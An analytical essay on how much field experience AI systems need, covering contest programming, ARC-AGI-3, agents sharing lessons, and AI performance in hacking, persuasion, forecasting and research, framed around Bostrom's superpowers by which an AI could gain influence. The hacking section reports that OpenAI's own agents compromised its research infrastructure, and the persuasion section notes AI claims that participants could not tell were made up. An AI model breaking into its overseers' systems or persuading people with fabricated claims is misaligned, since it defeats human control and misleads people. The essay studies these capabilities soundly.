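If every field needs its own experience, we might expect a model trained for one field to beat a general one there. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the two in programming contests. OpenAI trained its general model o1 further on hard programming problems to produce a specialised model, o1-ioi. Its engineers also designed a procedure for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and submitted the most promising ones.

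| Model | Rating on Codeforces, a contest site | Points at the 2024 Olympiad (gold: about 360) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (general) | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi (specialised) | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 (general, newer) | 2724 | 396 |

Specialising o1 raised its rating by more than 500 points, but o3, the next general model, scored higher than the specialised model without any procedure designed for the contest. It had developed its own way of checking its work. When an answer was hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slower but simpler, and compared the two programs' outputs.

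The comparison isn't quite even, because o1-ioi took part in the live contest and OpenAI tested o3 on the same problems afterwards. More importantly, o3 had plenty of practice. OpenAI trained it through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success, and used far more computing power than for o1. So the result shows that a general model can succeed without preparation that people design for one contest, though it may still need experience of programming.

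Developers still find specialisation worthwhile. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) reports that a general version of one model, without reinforcement learning on code, scored 304 points on Olympiad problems, and 502 after five rounds of refining its answers. The team still built a specialised system for the 2026 contest. In biology, Hong and colleagues mention newer specialised models, such as Biomni Lab, whose training on genetic data and laboratory protocols greatly reduces errors in analysing DNA sequences. Faulty sequences were one of the main problems with the general models in their trial.

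In medicine, law and finance, unlike in programming contests, much of the best data is private and it can take years to find out whether a decision was right. A model trained on a hospital's records could easily beat a more capable general model at predicting what will happen to that hospital's patients. But this advantage would come from access to the records, and it might disappear if the general model could read them too.

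### Learning an unfamiliar environment

AlphaZero's 44 million games raise the question of how much experience an AI needs. AI researcher François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how different the new tasks are from familiar ones. If two programs play chess equally well and had the same built-in knowledge, the one that needed fewer games to learn is more intelligent. On this definition, great skill alone is no evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce it by giving a system enough practice.

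Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests based on this idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the foundation's latest test, a set of 135 short computer games that it invented. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so a player has to learn mainly by trying things out.

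The score depends on how many actions the AI needs compared with people:

$$\text{score for a level} = \left(\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)\right)^2$$

If people take 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. Later levels count for more because they require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones. The foundation says that humans can solve all the games. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed the first time they saw them.

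In March 2026, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.50 percent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model that completes only the first of five levels as efficiently as people do earns 6.7 percent for that game, so Claude must have scored less than that in most games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent in September on the foundation's standard harness, a set-up in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write.

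Astra scored 99.9 percent on a second harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. These features made more difference than extra thinking. With them, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", while its best score without them, at maximum effort, was 62.7 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with the features turned on. Low scores on the official harness therefore partly reflect how much of its own experience a model can keep, as well as how well it can learn.

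On the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could complete the games. But Astra cost about $315 a game at maximum effort, while the foundation paid its human participants less than $20.

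Astra learned small, unfamiliar worlds from less experience than people needed, which suggests that a highly capable AI need not start as a slow beginner in every new environment. Prior knowledge has little chance to help in these games, so the result also weakens an argument in *ARC-AGI-3* itself that AI systems can reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and exact feedback.

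These games do give exact feedback, though, because a player finds out at once when a level is complete. Their rules never change, the same action always has the same effect in the same situation, and no opponent has hidden information. A person learning to run a factory has none of these advantages. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects that tests based on Chollet's definition may measure an aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

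Practice on similar puzzles could raise scores as well. The foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier tests, because Google's Gemini 3 used their colour code correctly without being told about it. To make such practice harder, the foundation keeps 110 of the new games private and designed them to differ from the 25 public ones. Preparation for one game can be useless for another. A strategy that researchers designed using a few of the public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another.

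### Learning on the job

Real work seldom provides a clear signal of success. *Echo* (2026) describes this problem for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. An agent that edits documents produces a detailed record of what it did and what changed, but the record doesn't show whether the user wanted those changes. *Echo* proposes that the agent learn from how users refine its work, but it would then learn only as fast as people correct it, and only about mistakes they notice.

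Silver and Sutton are more optimistic and predict an "era of experience", in which AI systems will learn mainly from their own actions instead of human data. When they wrote in 2025, language models typically carried little or nothing over from one conversation to the next. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn continuously over months or years, as people do, and to judge their actions by measured consequences instead of an expert's opinion. A health assistant could use its user's resting heart rate and hours of sleep, and a language tutor could use exam results. The user would choose the goal, and the system would work out which measurements to combine.

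The world offers plenty of measurements of outcomes, but many are too noisy to teach an AI much about a single decision. For example, an AI's advice about suppliers might raise a company's profit by 1 percent, while interest rates, competitors and the weather move profit up or down by 10 percent a year.

An agent can learn how its environment works without rewards. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) trains language agents on the results of actions they try themselves. An agent might learn, for example, that submitting a form without a date produces an error message. It still needs examples, instructions or rewards to learn which results to aim for.

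The agent also has to keep what it learns. Its developer can retrain the model on its experience, which changes the numerical weights that determine its behaviour, or the agent can write notes and consult them later, as Astra did within each game. Notes take effect immediately and people can check them, but the agent has to find the right note at the right moment. Retraining is more like the way chess players absorb patterns, but it is slower and can damage skills the model already had (catastrophic forgetting). Some research systems from 2026 rely on written lessons, which suggests that, for now, agents can learn on the job without a solution to catastrophic forgetting.

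### Sharing lessons between copies

A team of AIs could share expertise by copying one another's memories. In *Forage V2* (2026), agents do something similar. After each task, they use ordinary documents to record what went wrong, and any other agent or person can read, criticise and adopt these lessons. The lessons also carry over between models, in this case Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet. A developer could go further and train a new model on the pooled experience of all the copies, then install it everywhere.

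Copies of an AI can learn more easily from noisy results if they share them. In the earlier example, it takes about 400 attempts to distinguish a decision that succeeds 55 percent of the time from one that succeeds 50 percent of the time. A manager who faces the decision twice a year will never find out. A thousand copies in similar companies could make 400 attempts in a few months, provided the companies let them share the results. Many companies would refuse because their competitors might be using the same AI.

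Agents that share lessons can spread false ones as easily as true ones. *Multi-Agent Agentic Graph Learning via Structural Signatures* (2026) therefore checks each agent's lessons against the other agents' records. Agents share a lesson only if the strategy it recommends would have improved results by at least a set amount for a minimum number of other agents, such as two.

The minimum number of other agents whose records must support a lesson should rise with the number of agents. Suppose a useless lesson has a 10 percent chance of seeming to help in any one agent's records. With two other agents, the chance that both support it is 1 percent. With ten, the chance that at least two support it is 26 percent, and with 100, it is almost certain. A system with thousands of copies would accumulate useless lessons unless it required support from a large share of the copies.

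### How much time copies save

Suppose a skill takes 10,000 hours of practice. A single AI that practised without a break would need about 14 months. If 1,000 copies split the work and fully pooled what they learned, they would need 10 hours. Now suppose learning the skill also requires 20 trials that take six months each, and each trial depends on the result of the last. The trials would take 10 years, however many copies there were.

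| Copies | 10,000 hours of practice | 20 successive six-month trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 months | 10 years |
| 10 | 6 weeks | 10 years |
| 1,000 | 10 hours | 10 years |
| 100,000 | 6 minutes | 10 years |

If mastering the field requires the practice and then the trials, using 1,000 copies instead of one reduces the total time from a little over 11 years to 10.

If 1,000 copies of an AI split 10,000 hours of practice, each needs only 10 hours, and AlphaZero shows that something close to this is possible. Its 5,000 game-playing chips produced as many games in nine hours as one chip would have produced in about five years. But the copies have to keep sharing what they learn. A thousand beginners who each practise for 10 hours don't gain an expert's experience between them, because much of an expert's practice consists of problems that beginners can't attempt. AlphaZero's games stayed useful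 because all the chips kept receiving the latest version of the network. Splitting the practice among 100,000 copies, for six minutes each, is unrealistic because it leaves hardly any time for later practice to build on earlier practice.

Silver and Sutton likewise suggest that slow trials may naturally limit how fast AI can improve itself, since even a drug designed with an AI's help takes time to test on patients. This limit applies only to improvements that depend on slow physical experience. AlphaProof's hundred million proofs, for example, required no such experience.

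Like the chemist who tested ten mixtures at once, a more intelligent AI might find a way to run some of the trials side by side. It might also find an early sign, such as a blood test result after one month, that reliably predicts the six-month result. Twenty successive trials would then take 20 months. The AI would need some six-month results to know that the sign was reliable, but doctors may already have recorded those in earlier trials.

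## Hacking, persuasion, forecasting and research: how much field experience has AI needed?

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom listed six "cognitive superpowers" that would let an AI gain influence if it were far better at them than people: intelligence amplification (making AI itself more intelligent), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He argued that an AI with the first could use it to acquire the others. Researchers have compared AI with human experts in four fields that match items on the list fairly closely. Hacking is one of the six, persuasion is a large part of social manipulation, forecasting is part of strategizing, and AI research is how an AI would amplify intelligence. If an AI needs long experience in every field, general models with little experience in these four should do badly in all of them.

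### Hacking

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. An experienced tester has seen many networks and knows which mistakes administrators tend to make. Much of this knowledge is published, and the rest is unusually easy to learn through practice, because an attempt to gain access either works or fails, often within seconds. A simulated network can run the same software as a real one, so an AI can attack it, see what happened and start again on a fresh copy.

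The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that this would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

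Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between 7 and 65 percent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of the model had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Chance alone could explain that improvement, but the newer version also completed a second network that no earlier model had completed.

AISI also tests models on shorter tasks and estimates how long a human expert would take to do the tasks that a model can complete reliably. With a tight limit on how much text a model could process, AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. As of February 2026, the task length that the best models could manage at this success rate had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take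 almost two years. But Mythos Preview, released about six months after Sonnet 4.5, completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and AISI had timed human experts on only some of them.

The 32-step network was weakly defended, and AISI had planted a route through it. Its hardest network so far, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no planted route. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two models had broken in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity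 simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The test made the models' job easier in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards and that nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. A set-up mistake also let the models start further inside than AISI had intended. Real intruders have to avoid detection by people who adapt to them. They get much worse feedback on that part of the work, because those who get thrown out may never learn what gave them away.

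AI has also succeeded outside simulations. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges that in July the company's own agents compromised its research infrastructure, after which the company temporarily shut down a service used for training.

We don't know how much practice at hacking these models had. Both Astra models are general-purpose language models, but developers usually train such models heavily on programming, which is closely related to hacking and just as easy to check. The developers may also have included hacking exercises. Zero Energy had no planted route for the models to have learned, and they worked by forming hypotheses about the network and running experiments to test them. GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took about 15 hours, so it gained whatever experience it needed of this network in less than a day.

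### Persuasion

Experience should affect which arguments persuaders choose and how they respond to resistance. But the feedback they get is often misleading. A fundraiser soon knows whether someone has donated, while a campaigner arguing about immigration usually can't tell whether a polite listener has changed their mind, let alone whether the change will last until the election.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or an AI that chatted about something unrelated.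 Participants weren't told whether their partner was human.

The human persuaders had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000 for the experts. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals themselves and had about eight paid hours to research them.

| Human persuaders | Relevant experience | Change in agreement, compared with unrelated chat | AI's lead |
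|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | none required | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | about 13 conversations | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | about 10,000 conversations | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.9 years of competition | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The professional canvassers did no better than members of the public who had advanced through a short tournament. The canvassers' experience was presumably in speaking rather than typing, so it may not have helped much. Individuals within each group also hardly differed in how persuasive they were, with an estimated standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so there was little variation for either experience or intelligence to predict.

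In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of closing the gap between the debaters and the AI. They gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards, these debaters made about 54 percent more factual claims per conversation but were only about 1 point more persuasive (95 percent confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

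The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims explained 89 percent of the variance in persuasiveness. (Averages hide most of the variation between individual conversations, so the number of claims wouldn't necessarily predict one person's reaction this well.) The number of accurate claims explained only 75 percent, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

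Bostrom distinguishes several kinds of superintelligence, including, in Sotala's summary, speed superintelligence, which thinks faster than people, and quality superintelligence, which is also vastly smarter. The AI's advantage in these conversations seems to be speed. But the slowed-down AI still matched some of the world's best debaters after they had spent hours studying it, so even at human speed it was an expert persuader by human standards.

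AI reached this level of persuasiveness without training designed for the task. Hackenburg and colleagues used ordinary models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and told them to persuade mainly by providing information. Earlier experiments had shown that this strategy worked best, so the models benefited from researchers' experience. Their training data also contained a huge amount of argument, and developers commonly adjust models to give answers people prefer, which may incidentally teach some persuasion.

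The format of the experiments somewhat favoured the AI. People could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, and nobody could use voice, face or reputation. We can't infer from the study how an AI would do in a courtroom or a negotiation.

A short exchange also leaves out most of what makes political influence last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the first three experiments about the same proposals again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The AI still had a small lead, but neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

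A politician also has to keep supporters for years, while opponents answer back and supporters remember broken promises. An AI with access to the same people every week might compensate for a fading effect by talking to them repeatedly, but nobody knows whether repeated conversations add up or just become annoying. So the study supports only the conclusion that AI with little or no special training can beat expert humans at changing a stranger's stated opinion in a text conversation.

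### Forecasting

Human experience has its worst reputation in political forecasting. From the 1980s to 2003, Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, they did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, and they were hardly more accurate in their own specialities than outside them. This agrees with Kahneman and Klein's view that practice builds reliable intuition only where there are reliable patterns and clear feedback.

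The superforecasters of Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project showed that generalists can forecast well. In a 2015 analysis of 743 participants by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, fluid reasoning and political knowledge each correlated with accuracy at roughly 0.2. Both correlations are probably lower than in the general population, because the participants were already above average in intelligence and political knowledge. How often people updated their forecasts was a much better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.5, though part of this must be because frequent updaters can use more recent news.

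Practice at forecasting mattered too, though a long career in one subject did not. A tutorial of about an hour in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy by around 10 percent, and the best forecasters treated forecasting as a skill they had to work at. The project's results therefore give little support to the view that experience in a field becomes more important than general ability among top performers.

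Learning from results is slow for a human forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 percent chance to events that really have a 70 percent chance of happening. She would have to answer about 340 questions before her score was worse than a perfect forecaster's by two standard errors. At 100 questions a year, that would take more than three years.

AI systems can learn faster from old questions. Their developers can give a system only the information that was available on some past date, ask for a forecast and compare it with what happened. They can then change the system's instructions and ask again, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes. A person can't forget last year's election in order to practise predicting it. (The method works only if the underlying model hasn't already read about the outcome.)

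Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that AI systems are now close. (He has since worked with a company that builds them.) He cites the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 announcement that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its set of questions.

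The most careful recent comparison comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that pits a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

| Period | AI team's score relative to the professionals |
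|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though the large variation between questions could hide a small real difference between the teams. Ranked individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than the ten best, at −12.1.

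In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to everyone, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times also reports that a developer at Preseen, one of the AI forecasting companies, turned $35 into $1.94 million, about 55,000 times as much, in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. In a fair market, nobody has more than about one chance in 55,000 of doing this by luck. But this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with enough people trying, a few will make such fortunes by luck. Results like this are poor evidence of skill because we hear about them only when they succeed, which is also why studies of champions can mislead.

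Most of these systems have had little training in forecasting itself. The blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) describes the usual design as a general model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process. The scaffold contains some of its designers' experience, and some companies add data that general models can't easily get. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models without these additions are only about six months behind. If that is right, improvements in general capability soon provide most of what specialised design adds.

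Matching people may also be less impressive in forecasting than in chess. If events are unpredictable, the best human forecasters could be close to the limit of what any person or AI can achieve, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. We can't yet tell from the Metaculus scores whether AI will level off near human performance or surpass it.

### From forecasting to governing and war

To decide what to do, a leader needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely a recession is if the government raises taxes and how likely it is otherwise. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary forecasting questions. Experts there told Alexander that AI was probably still worse at them than the best superforecasters.

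Even an accurate conditional forecast doesn't show what a policy would cause. Governments tend to raise taxes when their finances are in trouble, so tax rises could predict recessions without causing them. To choose well, a leader has to separate the effect of the policy from the reasons for adopting it. Such a judgement is hard to check, even by re-running old questions, because nobody sees what would have happened under the other choice.

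Tournaments also supply the questions. They specify exactly what counts as a yes and when the answer will be known, usually within months. A minister or a general has to notice which question matters, and may not find out for years whether the decision was right. Opponents in a war also hide their plans and change them in response to what they see, whereas forecasts in a tournament don't change the outcome.

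Finally, someone has to carry out the decision, and a general with a good plan still needs fuel and officers who trust the order. The Swedish chief executives discussed earlier stood out from other professionals mainly in noncognitive ability, which suggests that leading an organisation takes more than good predictions. An AI that advised a competent leader might not need these other skills, so its forecasts could still bring it influence. But the tournament results don't show that an AI could govern or command by itself.

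### Research

A new doctoral student can often run experiments within months. It takes much longer to learn which questions are worth asking and how to tell whether a disappointing result means the idea is wrong or the experiment was too weak. Feedback on these decisions is slow, because reviewers may take months to respond and other scientists may need years to find out whether an idea is useful.

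Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents can make such decisions. They took the main research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect when the data in a table have changed in character. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 to spend on the model and additional computing power for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper on their question.

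They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computer set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 people Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the ones the original researchers started with. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too soon. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally new one in the days that remained. Instead, it argued that no approach of this kind could work. One reviewer called that "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts don't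 show that something is impossible.

Before submitting, the agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These systems raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, and the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds. The agents responded by qualifying and narrowing their claims. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

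Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running agents, and most of the same problems appeared. Newer models might do better. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose abilities in AI research the company had deliberately limited.

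OpenAI has the opposite incentive, since it wants to show that its systems speed up research. In September 2026, it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

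OpenAI's figures also show that people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If half of all six-hour tasks need no intervention, and the need for one is equally likely to arise in any hour of work, an agent would complete only about one in 16 tasks of three eight-hour days without help, and about one in 100 tasks of a full working week. This is a rough calculation, because people may sometimes intervene when they don't have to, and OpenAI used an AI to classify the tasks.

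Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Kirgis and colleagues found the agents weakest at this kind of judgement, so their account of how people and agents divide the work matches OpenAI's, despite their different incentives.

Results in mathematics look much stronger. De Neufville changed his mind about AI forecasters partly because language models could now solve important open problems in mathematics. In November 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) listed a report that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A claim like this means little until other mathematicians have checked the proof. Another announcement on the same day claimed a proof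 of a more general version without AI.

Even if the proof is correct, it does not show that AI has the judgement the agents lacked. Mathematicians have known for more than 160 years that the Riemann hypothesis is worth proving, and a proof either works or doesn't. AI can also easily practise on proofs in a formal language, as AlphaProof did. The agents in Kirgis's study had to decide what would count as a good answer to their question, and no program could check that decision.

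### Experience, judgement or something else?

Kirgis and colleagues disagree about what the agents lacked. Some blame a lack of creativity, others poor judgement, and others a tendency to stick with an early conclusion. These explanations may be compatible with the idea that the agents lacked experience. When people say a senior scientist has good judgement, they often mean that she has seen many projects fail and recognises the signs.

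The agents had second-hand experience from published papers, but papers are a biased record of research. Scientists mostly publish what worked and leave out the months they spent on ideas that didn't. A model that learns from papers therefore gets few examples of someone abandoning a bad approach and starting again, which the agents failed to do. This explanation fits the failure well, but nobody has tested it.

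The agents also seemed to misjudge how fast they could work. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models learn from human writing how long work takes, although an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in a few hours. If this explanation is right, the agent lacked experience of working on a project for days as an AI, which no human expert could have written down for it.

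Other failures had little to do with a lack of experience. The agents acknowledged rules about the length of the paper and the time for exploration, then lost track of them as the project went on, which looks like a memory problem. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a test by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Leading models played a complex board game 30 times and could write down what they had learned, but they didn't improve. Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that this inability to learn from experience is not permanent, at least in small worlds with clear feedback.

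General capability also mattered. In trial runs without extended reasoning, the same model reviewed the literature badly and wrote much worse papers. Extended reasoning gave it no more experience of research but improved its work, though not enough to satisfy the reviewers.

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. A developer could have agents carry out 1,000 research projects, ask experts to grade them, and train a model on the results. If the trained model made better decisions on new questions than an otherwise identical model without this training, the untrained model had lacked experience. If a more capable model did just as well without the training, experience would not have been essential. At $3,000 a project, the agents would cost $3 million, plus the computing power for their experiments. If an expert needed two days to grade each paper, the grading would take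 about nine working years, or about a month for 100 experts. A large AI company could afford this. However, the model would learn what experts think of a paper, and it might take years to find out whether they were right.

The table compares the four fields. The last column rates confidence that AI matches experienced people, first on the tasks researchers have tested and then in the wider field.

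| Field | Speed of feedback | Can it be simulated? | AI results | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Seconds for most steps, but slow or absent on what alerts defenders | Mostly, except for human defenders | Two models broke into AISI's hardest network in every completed run | High for networks that nobody is watching; low against an active security team |
| Persuasion | Minutes for a donation, months for a lasting change of mind | Only partly, because real people have to react | AI beat elite debaters and professional canvassers in short text conversations | High for short conversations; low for lasting political influence |
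| Forecasting and strategy | Weeks or months for forecasts, years for policies | Past questions can serve as practice; wars and policies mostly can't | AI is about level with top forecasters | Fairly high for ordinary forecasts; low for governing or war |
| Research | Seconds for code and formal proofs, months or years for the value of an idea | Engineering and formal proofs, yes; the importance of a question, no | Agents did the engineering, but experts rejected both papers | High for engineering; low for choosing and steering projects |
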